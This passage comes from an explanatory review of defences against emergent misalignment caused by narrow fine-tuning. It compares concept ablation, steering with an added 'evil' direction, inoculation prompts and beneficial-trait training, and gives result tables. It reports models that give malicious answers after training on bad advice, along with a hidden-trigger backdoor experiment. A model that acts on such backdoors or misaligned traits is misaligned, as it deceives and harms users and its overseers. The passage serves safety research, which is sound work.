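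However, removing these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The method can separate two behaviours only if the network represents them in different directions, which it apparently did not do here. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, but none removed the misalignment. The experiments used a single model, so the directions may be easier or harder to separate in others.

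*BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes a milder intervention, a penalty that applies only when fine-tuning strengthens selected features in the direction of misalignment.

Kaczér and colleagues tested a related method that adds an "evil" direction during training. Like an inoculation instruction, the added direction supplies the trait, so training doesn't need to build it into the weights. The table compares this method with other defences for the 32B model trained on bad medical advice.

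| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 64.3% |
| Inoculation instruction | 5.8% | 44.6% |
| Adding an "evil" direction | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's predictions | 2.5% | 37.7% |
| Mixing in 5% selected harmless examples | 7.9% | 59.2% |

Adding the direction almost eliminated both behaviours. On insecure code, it cut misalignment in the same model from 4.2% to almost zero, but reduced bad answers to coding questions only from 56.7% to 46.3%. Insecure code seems easier to separate from general malice than harmful medical advice is. In a small test with reinforcement learning on maths, however, adding the direction prevented any improvement, while an inoculation instruction did no harm.

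### What developers need to know in advance

The methods require different kinds of knowledge about the unwanted behaviour.

| Method | What developers need before training |
|---|---|
| Beneficial-trait training | A description of good behaviour and a grader that can recognise it |
| Inoculation prompting | Words that the model already associates with the unwanted trait |
| Concept ablation | Directions that represent the trait, access to the activations, and a wanted behaviour that does not depend on those directions |

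Inoculation can work without a precise description. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a particular string of characters appeared in the request. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without naming the string, largely prevented the misbehaviour. An instruction that mentioned only malice was much less effective, so developers had to know that some hidden trigger existed.

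The model must also associate the words with the intended behaviour. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to use capitals.

Nadaf found the directions for concept ablation before any harmful fine-tuning, but had to know that recklessness was the relevant contrast. Wang and colleagues rely less on guessing, because they compare the model before and after fine-tuning and look for the features that changed most. But their method requires someone to have first trained a misaligned model and noticed how it misbehaves.

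Beneficial-trait training requires the least knowledge of what might go wrong. Developers do not have to predict that training on bad car advice will lead a model to suggest bank robbery, provided that the good traits they reward also discourage such answers. But it does depend on accurate grading. If the grader rewards a cautious tone as if it were honesty, reinforcement learning may spread that tone to new situations instead of honesty.
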